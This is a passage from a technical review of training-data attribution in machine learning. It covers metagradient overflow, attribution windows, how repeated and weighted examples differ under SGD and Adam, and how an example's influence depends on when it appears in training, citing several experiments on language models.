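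For an 86M model, they first tried to take the derivative back through the full run of 30,518 updates. The norm of the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward. Compounded over the run, that gives

1.004^30,518 ≈ 10⁵³ and 1.005^30,518 ≈ 10⁶⁶

Standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A metagradient that starts with a norm near 1 would pass this limit after about 18,000 to 22,000 steps. The calculation reaches the earliest updates last, so the first 27% to 42% of the training run would have no finite scores. In the experiment, 44.7% of the 512-token blocks of training data had no finite score.

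Higher-precision arithmetic could store these derivatives, since a 64-bit number can hold values up to about 10³⁰⁸, but it would not make the predictions accurate. Retraining could not plausibly change a test loss by more than a few units. If the derivative is 10⁵⁰, the linear approximation can therefore hold only for weight changes of around 10⁻⁵⁰ or smaller, and removing a block changes its weight by 1, which is far outside that range.

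Lee and colleagues then clipped the metagradient, limiting its size at each backward step, and left the training run unchanged. Every score became finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each value came from 12 retrained models and was not distinguishable from chance, though a moderate correlation is also hard to rule out with so few models. Clipping did not produce useful predictions in this test, but clipped scores are not exact derivatives, so the test does not show what exact derivatives would have predicted.

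Increasing the constant inside the square root in AdamW's denominator should make the derivative better behaved, but at the two larger values Lee and colleagues tried, the model failed to learn arithmetic, solving 0 of the 200 problems instead of 189. No training setting they tried both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the full run.

### Shorter attribution windows

First-order influence estimates were much more successful over attribution windows, which start from a saved checkpoint and cover only a short stretch of further training. Each window was tested by removing random blocks from it, training again from the same checkpoint, and comparing the results with the predictions. The table gives the LDS for several window lengths.

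| Model | Updates in the window | Blocks per update | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86M | 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 86M | 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 86M | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86M | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86M | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 152M | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

With 256 blocks per update, the straight-line prediction lost its accuracy between 100 and 400 updates. Overflow cannot be the reason, because at the growth rate in the full run, 400 updates would make the metagradient only about five to seven times larger, which is far from too large to store. These windows also used exact derivatives, which rules out errors in an approximate Hessian.

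The table does not establish a general limit on the number of updates. Batch size and window length often changed together, and Lee and colleagues did not run the 86M model for 100 updates of 512 blocks each, which would have helped separate their effects. Most settings also used only one seed.

The most thorough tests used four training windows of the 152M model, starting when it could solve 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems. For each window, Lee and colleagues retrained the model 48 times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks, and measured the loss on eight test problems. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the window where the model had just begun to solve the problems.

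A much simpler score, the product of gradients at the starting checkpoint, reached an LDS of only 0.13 and 0.21 in the two 152M windows tested. Following the updates clearly adds information, even over a short stretch. Two stronger competing methods, including SOURCE, exceeded the computing budget, so the experiment does not show whether this accuracy requires exact derivatives.

The effects in these windows were small. Removing 1% of the blocks produced loss changes with a standard deviation of 0.08% of the original loss in the earliest window and about 1.1% in the later windows. Accurate predictions of changes this small do not show that the same scores would predict a change large enough to prevent the model from learning the skill.

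### Why MAGIC worked in other settings

MAGIC's original results would be hard to reconcile with a limit of a few hundred updates. Ilyas and Engstrom trained their ResNet-9 from scratch for 600 updates, in batches of 1,000, and the LDS was still 0.96. The learning rate was also much higher than in the language models, although learning rates are not directly comparable across optimisers and architectures.

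The training procedure is one likely explanation, because Ilyas and Engstrom used a smooth version of ResNet-9 training. Whether predictions fail depends on how much the updates enlarge and nonlinearly distort a difference between two runs, which the number of updates indicates only roughly.

Large batches may also make predictions more accurate, because each example contributes a smaller share of the update. Dropping one example then causes a smaller initial change, and the new errors depend on the square of that change. The high LDS values in windows with 512 blocks per update fit this explanation, but those windows were also short in the 86M model, so the evidence does not isolate the effect of batch size.

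Starting from a pretrained or partly trained model also helps, but does not guarantee accurate predictions. The 400-update window in which Lee and colleagues' predictions failed started after 2,755 updates, when the 86M model was just beginning to solve the test problems. Of the four 152M windows, the one with the weakest predictions came at the same stage. Curvature may change faster when a model is learning new skills than during ordinary fine-tuning, but no experiment has yet separated this effect from those of differences in batch size, optimiser and architecture.

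Other researchers have used shorter derivatives. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, for example, uses them to learn which training data to give more weight.

The 2026 paper takes derivatives over segments of a training run instead of the whole run. This is one of several changes that let the method handle bigger models and datasets.

### What attribution windows leave out

A window's scores estimate each block's effect on the model at the end of that window. Later training may strengthen, weaken or reverse that effect (see the section on timing), so adding up the scores from successive windows does not give the scores for the full run. Estimating a block's effect on the final model would require carrying the derivative back from the end of the run through all the later updates, which brings back the original problem of differentiating through a long run.

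Windows also measure changes in loss, which may not coincide with the appearance of a skill. In the windows that Lee and colleagues checked, the number of correct answers changed by only a few out of 200, and the larger jump in accuracy came later.

Even accurate scores may apply to only one run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimiser or the constant in AdamW's denominator. The rank correlations between the lists of scores were between −0.01 and 0.09, and those across seeds were between 0.00 and 0.08. A block that was very helpful in one run was therefore hardly more likely than any other to be helpful in another run.

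Averaging scores over runs might give a more stable ranking, but it would take many training runs. Suppose the scores from any two runs correlate at 0.05 because they share a small common part and otherwise vary independently. Two separate averages over 100 runs each would then correlate at about 0.84.

Patterns among whole families of data were more consistent. Worked examples and isolated facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the whole window, and almost equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. Individual blocks in these families therefore had strong effects in both directions, but the average scores were close to zero, so neither family was helpful overall.

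To measure the effect of a whole family, Lee and colleagues returned to the checkpoint where the 152M model solved 17 problems. In each run, they removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs. They used three seeds for each family and three for a random deletion of the same size. The last column shows how common each family was among the most helpful 5% of blocks, relative to its share of the data.

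| Blocks removed | Problems solved out of 200 | Relative share of most helpful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 | – |
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 |
| Isolated facts | 126 | 2.14 |
| Code traces | 139 | 1.39 |
| Explanations in words | 144 | 1.21 |
| Web text | 163 | 0.16 |

Removing the worked examples stopped the model from solving any of the test problems. The average scores were near zero and did not predict such a large effect. Ranking the four kinds of arithmetic by their share of the most helpful blocks gave the same order as the deletions, but two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also used the same format as the test, so the model may have lost the ability to answer in that format as well as the ability to calculate. Removing web text raised the proportion of arithmetic in the remaining data, which may explain why accuracy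 improved.

A model's performance can depend heavily on data from before a window. In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86M model on web text and another on code, then gave both the same 800 updates of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Estimates over windows within the arithmetic phase had an LDS above 0.99 for both models, but they could not score the code because it came before those windows.

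## Repeated exposure to the same data

Developers repeat data on purpose when good text is scarce, and by accident when a corpus contains copies. An exposure is one update that uses a given example, so an example that appears in ten batches has ten exposures. A data weight of 10 is equivalent to ten exposures for a model trained to the minimum of its loss. During training, however, the two can lead to very different parameters, because each exposure acts on a model that the earlier ones have changed.

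### Ten exposures or a weight of ten

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and an example's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and 1. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.1, each exposure moves the parameter a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so k exposures move it to 1 − 0.9ᵏ. A single update with the example weighted by k multiplies the first gradient by k and moves the parameter to 0.1k.

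| k | k separate exposures | One update at weight k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 3.00 |

A single exposure has an influence score of 0.1, and extrapolating it linearly gives exactly the last column. The first-order approximation is therefore exact for one heavily weighted update but poor for repeated exposures. Each repeated exposure has a smaller effect than the last because the gradient shrinks as the model fits the example. The weighted update multiplies the gradient measured before the model had learned anything, so a weight above 20 leaves the parameter further from 1 than it started. If the extra weight instead goes into a loss that the model then minimises completely, the prediction can overshoot but the parameter cannot.

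Researchers in online learning, where a model updates on one example at a time, met this problem when they gave some examples large weights. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2023) explains that multiplying the gradient by a large weight can carry an update far beyond what a small loss requires. Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, designed a rule for linear models under which an update at weight a + b equals an update at weight a followed by one at weight b. For a squared loss and an input x, an update at weight h covers

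1 − e^{−hηx²}

of the distance, where η is the learning rate. In the example above this is 63% at a weight of 10 and 95% at a weight of 30, close to the results of separate exposures. The rule stands in for exposures that follow one another directly, however, and in ordinary training other examples come in between.

Increasing an example's weight also comes closer to repeating it when the extra weight is spread over many updates. Suppose a run already contains ten exposures, which take the parameter to 0.65. Doubling the example's weight at all ten takes it to 0.89, while adding ten more exposures instead takes it to 0.88. Linear extrapolation from the derivative at the original weights gives 1.04. Nearly all the error in this estimate comes from the extrapolation, and little comes from substituting weight for repetition.

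### A heavily weighted gradient under Adam

With Adam, a large weight on one update can have less effect than the derivative predicts, and later updates can reverse it. Suppose a parameter has had a gradient of 1 for a long time. Both running averages equal 1, so each update moves the parameter by exactly the learning rate, ignoring the small constant in the denominator and any weight decay. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, multiplying the gradient at one step by 100 gives

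m = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9  
v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100² = 10.999  
update = 10.9/√10.999 ≈ 3.3 times the normal size

The derivative of the update with respect to the weight is 0.099 at a weight of 1. Extending it to a weight of 100 predicts an update 1 + 99 × 0.099 = 10.8 times the normal size, but no weight can make this update more than about 3.3 times the normal size. The prediction fails because the new squared gradient supplies only a thousandth of v at a weight of 1 but almost all of it at a weight of 100.

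The two averages also return to normal at different speeds. After 14 more updates, m has lost most of the extra gradient but v has lost hardly any, and updates become smaller than normal. After 100, updates are less than a third of their normal size. If the gradient stays at 1, the parameter loses its lead over the unweighted run about 42 updates after the weighted update, when the derivative still predicts a lead of 94 ordinary updates. The parameter then falls behind.

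Under Adam, a hundred separate exposures with the same gradient would each move the parameter by the normal amount, so their effects would add exactly. This is the reverse of the SGD example, where a weighted update matched the linear estimate and separate exposures did not. A real gradient would shrink or change direction as the model learned, so repetition under Adam usually combines both kinds of nonlinearity.

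### Adding up the exposures of one example

When an example has several exposures, Hara and colleagues add one score for each. In the run with ten exposures, all the scores are the same:

0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039

Early exposures to an example produce large gradients, but many later updates shrink their effects. Late exposures produce small gradients, and few updates follow them. The scores for the ten exposures add up to 0.39, but removing the example from the whole run changes the result by 0.65.

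The sum of the first-order effects of omitting each exposure is the exact derivative with respect to the example's data weight. It underestimates the effect of removing the example entirely because each term is calculated with the example's other exposures still in place. Those exposures would partly make up for the missing one, but a run without the example has none of them.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, add a term for this. Let Δ be the estimated difference between the parameters of the run without example i and those of the original run. At each update that uses example i, their recursion is

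Δ ← (I − ηH_t)Δ + (η/B)(∇ℓᵢ + HᵢΔ)

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of that example's loss, H_t is the Hessian of the whole batch and B is the batch size. At other updates, only the first part applies. Leaving out HᵢΔ gives Hara and colleagues' sum. Including it cancels the example's own contribution to H_t, so that the example no longer shrinks a difference caused by its own absence. In the ten-exposure run, the recursion gives the true answer of 0.65.

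The Newton approximation makes the same correction at a trained optimum. When a convex model trains on the full dataset at every update for long enough, the plain sum converges to the classical influence estimate and the accumulative version to the Newton approximation.

The correction is large in this example because no other data come between the exposures. If nine examples favouring 0 come before each exposure to the one favouring 1, the plain sum is exact for one epoch and at most about 6% too small after any number of epochs. The error therefore depends on how much the example's exposures affect one another, not only on how many there are. They affect one another more when few other examples constrain the same parameters.

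Shi and colleagues compared the two estimates with retraining on three classification tasks, each with only 400 training examples: predicting income, sorting messages from two computer forums, and telling handwritten 1s from 7s. For small neural networks on clean data, the correction reduced the typical error in the predicted loss change by 17% on average. Ranking improved modestly. On the forum messages, for example, Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, rose from 0.22 to 0.26.

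The gap widened in longer runs. On the forum messages, Shi and colleagues tracked both estimates for almost 40 epochs and compared the top 10% of examples under each estimate with the true top 10%. They measured overlap as the number of examples in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For the neural network, the plain sum's overlap fell from 0.82 at epoch 2 to below 0.7 at epoch 38, while the accumulative estimate's stayed above 0.8. For logistic regression, the plain sum's overlap ended at about 0.4 and the accumulative estimate's at just over 0.6.

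A further test on handwritten digits included TracIn, which sums gradient products over the training run without tracking how each update affects later ones. The rank agreement between its estimates and retraining results was 0.82 after 4 epochs and −0.15 after 32. Agreement for DVEmb, a faster approximation of unrolling, fell only from 0.78 to 0.67, or to 0.70 with the accumulative correction.

The paper's theory is less convincing than its experiments. One theorem implies that in strongly convex problems the plain sum's error shrinks towards zero as training continues. Fitting the mean of ten numbers with full-batch training is a counterexample, because the plain sum settles at 0.09 for an example whose removal changes the mean by 0.10.

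The accumulative estimate also takes much more computation. Shi and colleagues' correction is different for each example, so one backward pass is no longer enough to score them all, and the computation grows by a factor equal to the number of training examples. They suggest using only the most important layers or applying the correction at random half the time, but neither would make the method practical for a pretraining corpus.

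### Simulating the loss curve

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, replace the single score with a simulator that predicts a test example's loss after every update. A developer specifies which examples the model will see and in what order, so questions such as "What if I duplicated this example ten times?" have a direct form. The simulator assumes that each batch changes the loss in two ways:

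new loss = α × old loss + β

Each training example has two fitted numbers. One adds to α and captures a multiplicative effect on the loss, and the other adds to β and captures an additive one. If two examples each halve the loss, training on both takes it from 100 to 50 and then to 25. The second example lowers the loss by 25 rather than 50 because the first has already reduced it. An additive score would assign the second example the same reduction whether it came first or second.

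The one-parameter SGD example fits this model exactly. Each exposure multiplies the remaining distance by 0.9 and the squared loss by 0.81, so α is 0.81 and β is zero. More generally, when the simulator repeats one example, each change in loss is α times the one before. The changes shrink if α is between 0 and 1 and grow if α is above 1. They can't grow and then shrink, so this repetition never produces a plateau, a sudden drop and a second plateau.

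Guu and colleagues fit these numbers to recorded loss curves, without using gradients or model parameters. They fine-tuned T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters, 32 times on each of two language-understanding tasks. Each run trained for four epochs on 64 examples from a pool of 100 and updated only a small set of parameters. They used 20 runs to fit the simulators, two to choose a setting and ten to test the predictions. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses across test examples.

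| Prediction method | Choosing a plausible cause or effect | Judging whether one text implies another |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn with gradients from every update | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Fitted additive effects | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Fitted multiplicative effects | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The second row is also additive, so much of the improvement comes from the observed losses. Combining both effects helped further here, but results varied when Guu and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's parameters. On a larger pronoun task with a different model, the correlation with both effects was only 0.38.

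These correlations are also not comparable with the LDS. They rank different test examples within a run, so a simulator can gain credit for learning which test examples are hard, while the LDS compares the same output across changed training sets. And each example in the table's runs had either four exposures or none. The results therefore say little about tenfold duplication, which would take the simulator well outside the runs it learned from. (Experiments that duplicate influential samples for the Pythia language models come in a later section.)

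The simulator needs at least two observed updates for every training example and cannot score an example it has never seen. Guu and colleagues also acknowledge that it misses facts a model can learn only from a combination of examples. For instance, a model might need one document stating that Paris is in France and another stating that France is in Europe to learn that Paris is in Europe. But the simulator tracks only the current loss, which may not change after the first document.

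### Extra epochs with diminishing returns

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, measure the value of repeating a whole dataset by comparing repetition with fresh data. Their effective reuse rate, E(K, N), is the factor by which a dataset of N examples must grow for a single pass to match K epochs on the original. If four epochs on a million examples do as well as one pass over three million, the rate is 3.

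They analysed linear regression trained with SGD, using the best constant learning rate for each number of epochs. When every direction in the data has some minimum amount of variation, there are two regimes:

- While K is much smaller than log N, E(K, N) is close to K, so a repeated epoch is worth almost as much as a fresh one.
- Once K is much larger than log N, E(K, N) levels off at a value proportional to log N.

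The plateau arises because the labels are noisy. More epochs bring the model closer to the best fit for its N examples, but that fit includes their noise, which only new examples can average out. In the second regime, the expected excess loss is about σ²d/(2N) regardless of K, where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of features.

The plateau's location depends on the data and the training procedure. Yan and colleagues also studied a noiseless problem with a few common features and many rare ones, as in natural language. In that problem, the limit grows as a power of N. In the first problem, the limit grows with log N because the learning rate is constant. With a suitably decaying rate, it does not keep growing with N.

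To test the idea on language models, they trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on each of five datasets, from 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens, and compared the results with a single pass over 200 billion tokens. The reuse rate kept pace with the number of epochs for about the first five, then fell behind. They defined the saturation point as the number of epochs at which the rate drops to three quarters of K. According to their fitted curve, this point rises slowly with dataset size and lies between about four and six epochs for the sizes they tested. An earlier formula, published by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, does not depend on dataset size in this way. Under that formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh data, and no number of epochs is worth more than about 16.4.

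Like the classical estimate, a derivative taken through the run would have missed even the early gains. Under SGD, raising every example's weight by 1% is the same as raising the learning rate by 1%. At the best learning rate, a small change in the learning rate has no first-order effect on the average test loss, so the examples' influence scores on that loss sum to zero. If a second epoch is treated as doubling every example's weight, the derivative therefore predicts no improvement, but in the regression problem the second epoch nearly halves the excess loss when N is large. The prediction is much the same under Adam, because dividing by √v̂ almost cancels a uniform change in the example weights.

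Counting exposures is more accurate at first. It treats every exposure as equally valuable, whether the example is new or repeated, so E(K, N) = K. This is correct in the first regime, but the value of the first exposure does not indicate where the plateau begins.

### Skills that appear only with repetition

Repeating examples can also help a model more than showing it new ones. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained small transformers on arithmetic and varied the number of distinct examples while holding the total number of exposures fixed. One task was to multiply two integers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every model in the table trained on 600 million exposures.

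| Distinct examples | Average exposures per example | Average accuracy | Models reaching 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Nearly all new | about 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

Models that saw nearly every example once always answered 0. Seeing each example six times helped little and twelve times helped a great deal, but models that saw each example 60 times overfitted and again failed to learn. Longer training did not help the models without repetition. None of 19 learned the task in 2 billion exposures, while 5 of 19 models trained repeatedly on 100 million distinct examples did.

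Moderate repetition also helped on the other two tasks. After a billion training exposures, models that repeatedly saw 25 million distinct examples had learned 62 of the first 100 greatest common divisors, while models that saw only new examples had learned 27. In the third task, predicting the eigenvalues of matrices, 4 of 30 models trained on repeated data reached 99% accuracy on a problem that none of the five models trained without repetition learned.

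Charton and Kempe then repeated only part of the data. A model reached 92% accuracy after seeing 150 million multiplication problems once each and another 25 million problems 18 times each. They chose the repeated examples at random, and careful selection did no better. The method worked only when repeated and new examples were mixed in the same batches.

First-order scores could not have predicted this benefit, which came from giving examples unequal exposure. A random subset has, on average, the same mean score as the whole dataset, so the predicted effect of shifting weight to it from the rest of the data is zero on average.

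*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism by which repetition could speed up such learning. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each input token contributes to a prediction. In the paper's simplified task, the answer depends on one of T tokens, and the model must learn both which token matters and how to turn it into an answer. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token contributes only 1/T of the signal and the output weights improve slowly. Until those weights improve, attending to the right token helps little. Progress in either the attention or the output weights then speeds up the other, so the loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

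Repeating the relevant token B times within an input shortens the plateau by a factor of about B. Repetition across inputs works differently. Suppose the relevant token is the same fixed token in a share p of the inputs and random in the rest, and each token is a list of d numbers. The model learns the right answer for the fixed token early, which draws its attention to the right position and helps it learn from all the other inputs. In the theory, the length of the plateau is proportional to

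T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, repeating the token in half of the inputs cuts the plateau to a quarter of its length, and repeating it in a tenth cuts the plateau by 17%. But when the share p is below about 3%, the formula gives a slightly longer plateau than with no repetition, because a small amount of repetition uses up varied inputs before the repeated token is common enough to help. The derivative at p = 0 therefore has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of larger shares, and extrapolating from it to p = 0.5 predicts a plateau 50% longer.

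Zucchet and colleagues measured the benefit on inputs without the repeated token, so it was not just memorisation of that token. They also found that repetition across inputs shortened the plateau in standard two-layer transformers trained with Adam, although the exact formula no longer held. The advantage was temporary, as learning with repetition was slower in the long run in the simplified model, and the more realistic models could also overfit.

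### Repetition in fine-tuning on long reasoning

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a large benefit from repetition in current language models. They fine-tuned pretrained models on long worked solutions written by other models. Every run in the table made 51,200 updates with one solution per update, so doubling the number of epochs halved the number of distinct solutions. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, and its last column gives the share of training tokens that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly.

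| Epochs | Distinct solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

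Accuracy rose until the models had almost memorised their training data. It then levelled off for Olmo3-7B and fell for the two Qwen3 models, with the smaller one peaking earliest. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop adding epochs. They chose each model's learning rate using single-epoch runs, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the gains.

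Part of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers. They finished 24% of attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32, and an unfinished attempt cannot be correct. The training solutions also did not have to be correct. In a separate experiment with 6,400 updates, models trained for 16 epochs on solutions with wrong final answers scored 29.3% on the science questions, compared with 23.4% for models trained on solutions with correct final answers. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, but they leave the cause of the repetition advantage open.

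Unlike in the multiplication task, a small experiment would have shown the direction of the effect, because two epochs already beat one for all three models. But it would not have shown how large the effect would be after many epochs. Olmo3-7B gained 5.4 percentage points from the second epoch. If every further epoch had added as much, it would have reached 98% after 16 epochs, but it reached only 38.5%.

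Validation loss on held-out solutions kept rising with more epochs even as accuracy on the reasoning problems improved. A developer who ranked repeated data by its estimated influence on that loss might therefore have rejected the runs with the highest accuracy.

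## How an example's effect depends on when it is seen

An example's effect depends on when the model sees it as well as how often, because later training can undo earlier training. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and trains once on each of 30 examples. For ten of them the loss is half the squared distance to 1, and for the other twenty it is half the squared distance to 0. With SGD, one example per update and a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter ends at 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 if the ten come last, and at 0.65 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.08 if they come first.

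Without the ten examples, the parameter would stay at 0 in either order, so removing them lowers it by 0.65 in one run and by 0.08 in the other. The table compares these effects with three estimates.

| Order | Actual effect of removal | Classical formula at the minimum | Classical formula at the endpoint | Unrolled scores, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples last | −0.65 | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.39 |
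| Ten examples first | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.31 | −0.05 |

The average loss has its minimum at 1/3 whatever the order of the examples, so a score computed there is the same for both runs. A score computed at the actual endpoint is worse, because it predicts the larger effect for the wrong run. The model has just learned the examples that came last, so their gradients are small, but it has mostly lost what it learned from the ones that came first, so their gradients are large. Unrolling ranks the two effects correctly but underestimates both, for the same reason as with repeated exposures.

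### When data mattered most in one run

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, measured how an example's influence on a language model varies with its position in training. They estimated trajectory-specific leave-one-out with the SGD formula, but split it into two parts. The first, which they call the example's data value embedding, depends only on the training example and the updates after it. The second is the gradient of the measured output. Once the embeddings are stored, scoring the examples for any new output takes one dot product per example.

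They replace each Hessian with products of gradients, which lets them compute the embeddings backward from the end of the run:

vᵢ = η(∇ℓᵢ − Σⱼ (∇ℓⱼ·∇ℓᵢ) vⱼ), over all examples j in later updates

Here vᵢ is the embedding of example i, η is the learning rate at its update, and each gradient is computed when the model trains on that example. An early document about quantum computing keeps most of its influence if few similar documents follow, but loses much of it if many do, because their gradients point in similar directions.

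Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, which they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection. Average influence on the final validation loss was very high for a short time at the start of training, fell to a low level for a long stretch, and then climbed gradually until the end.

Two effects explain the pattern. Gradients are large at the start of training, so early examples move the parameters a long way. The gradients then shrink quickly, and the estimated curvature shrinks with them, so later updates erase less of that movement. After this opening phase, gradients stay at roughly the same size, so an example from the middle of the run has about the same initial effect as one from the end. More of the middle example's effect is erased, though, because many more updates follow it.

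Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate, so the curve does not directly show the effect of removing a batch. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 2,000 updates and later declined. At update 20 it was about 1% of its maximum, so a batch at that point had about a hundredth of the effect of a batch with the same normalised score at the peak learning rate. The early spike therefore means that the model was very sensitive to training at that stage, but the first few batches did not necessarily have the largest effect.

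A training experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the practical conclusion. They trained the same model, varying only when they selected batches with gradients similar to those of validation data. Selecting batches this way only in the early and late stages worked almost as well as doing so throughout. Doing so only in the opening stage, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the improvement. The experiment tested when selection helps, but did not test the individual scores.

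They compared individual scores with leave-one-out retraining only on small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits with SGD. For a small convolutional network, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.82 when they removed each of 100 examples from the last epoch alone, and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten epochs. The decline fits the earlier finding that scores for separate exposures leave out how the exposures affect one another. They also tested the scores indirectly with a ResNet-18 trained on photographs with Adam. Choosing training data by score gave more accurate models than any competing method, and the scores identified mislabelled examples about as well as influence functions did.

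The language-model results differ from the retraining tests in several ways. The language model trained with AdamW, while the embeddings assume SGD. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, this substitution made rankings clearly less accurate. The method also compresses gradients with random projections and ignores interactions between layers. Wang and colleagues prove that the linearisation error stays bounded however long the run is, but the proof requires the maximum learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. They also warn that adding up embeddings for a whole dataset may be less accurate than scoring single examples. The three stages are therefore better evidence about broad timing than about the effect of deleting a source.

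Timing can also change which example looks most influential. In a GPT-2 run on Wikipedia text, Wang and colleagues used an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game as the test. The original passage had the most influence on its copy after two and three epochs, but after one epoch a passage about the history of war ranked higher, because the model had trained on the original during the low-influence stage.

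### Influence as a covariance

An embedding estimates how one update affects the endpoint. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead measure how the influence of one example on another changes from checkpoint to checkpoint, which they call stagewise attribution. They use the Bayesian influence function, which replaces a single trained model with a probability distribution over models.

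In this distribution, a model with parameters θ has a probability proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ))

where wᵢ and ℓᵢ are again the data weight and loss of example i, so models that fit the data well are more likely. Raising wᵢ by a small amount ε multiplies each model's probability by about 1 − εℓᵢ(θ), after which the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The average of a measured output φ then changes at the rate

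∂E[φ]/∂wᵢ = −(E[ℓᵢφ] − E[ℓᵢ]E[φ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

This covariance is the Bayesian influence function. If φ is the loss on a test example, and models that do well on example i also tend to do well on the test example, the covariance is positive and the score is negative. A negative score means the training example helps. The formula does not require a Hessian or training that has reached a minimum. When the classical assumptions hold, it approaches the classical formula as the amount of data grows.

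To apply the method to a real network, Lee, Smith and colleagues start from a saved checkpoint and take gradient steps with added noise, using a penalty to keep the parameters nearby. They record the losses along the way and compute their covariance, which describes models near that checkpoint. They can also include examples that the model has not yet been trained on, to estimate the effect of introducing them. But the method does not account for later updates, so it cannot estimate how much of an effect remains at the end of training.

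### Why influence can peak or change sign

Suppose that during training the distribution shifts from one kind of solution, U, to another, V. At some point it has probability π of being in U and 1 − π of being in V. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has three parts:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = π Cov_U + (1 − π) Cov_V + π(1 − π)ΔᵢΔⱼ

Cov_U and Cov_V are the covariances within each kind of solution, and Δᵢ is how much higher the average loss on example i is in U than in V. The last term comes from the shift between the two kinds of solution. Its factor π(1 − π) is close to zero when one kind dominates and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two are equally likely, so influence can peak in the middle of the transition. The peak is largest for the examples whose average loss differs most between U and V.

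For example, suppose both within-solution covariances are −0.1 and Δᵢ and Δⱼ are both 1. When π is 0.99, the total is −0.09 and the score is +0.09, so example i appears harmful to example j. When π is 0.5, the total is +0.15 and the score is −0.15, so example i appears helpful. Once V dominates, the score is positive again. Influence can also change sign permanently if Cov_U and Cov_V have opposite signs.

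A first-order approximation can fail badly near such a transition. If losses hardly vary within each solution, removing example i multiplies the odds of U by e^Δᵢ. With π = 0.5 and Δᵢ = 5, the probability of U rises to 0.993, but linear extrapolation from the derivative gives 1.75. Scores can also be too small before the transition begins or after it ends. With π = 0.01 and a group whose differences sum to 10, removing the group raises the probability of U from 0.01 to 0.996, but the sum of the scores gives only 0.11.

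The derivation applies to a probability distribution, but a training run follows a single path. Lee, Smith and colleagues describe the connection between the two as the main gap in their theory, so experiments are needed to test whether real networks behave this way.

### Dogs, cats and sparrows

Their main test used a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network learns broad distinctions first. It separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then closely related kinds such as dogs and cats.

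The influence of the dog example followed these stages. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example helped it learn about sparrows and hindered learning about pines. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, the example started to hinder learning about sparrows. It helped with cats for longer, until the network began to tell cats from dogs. The harm peaked each time as the network started to make the relevant distinction.

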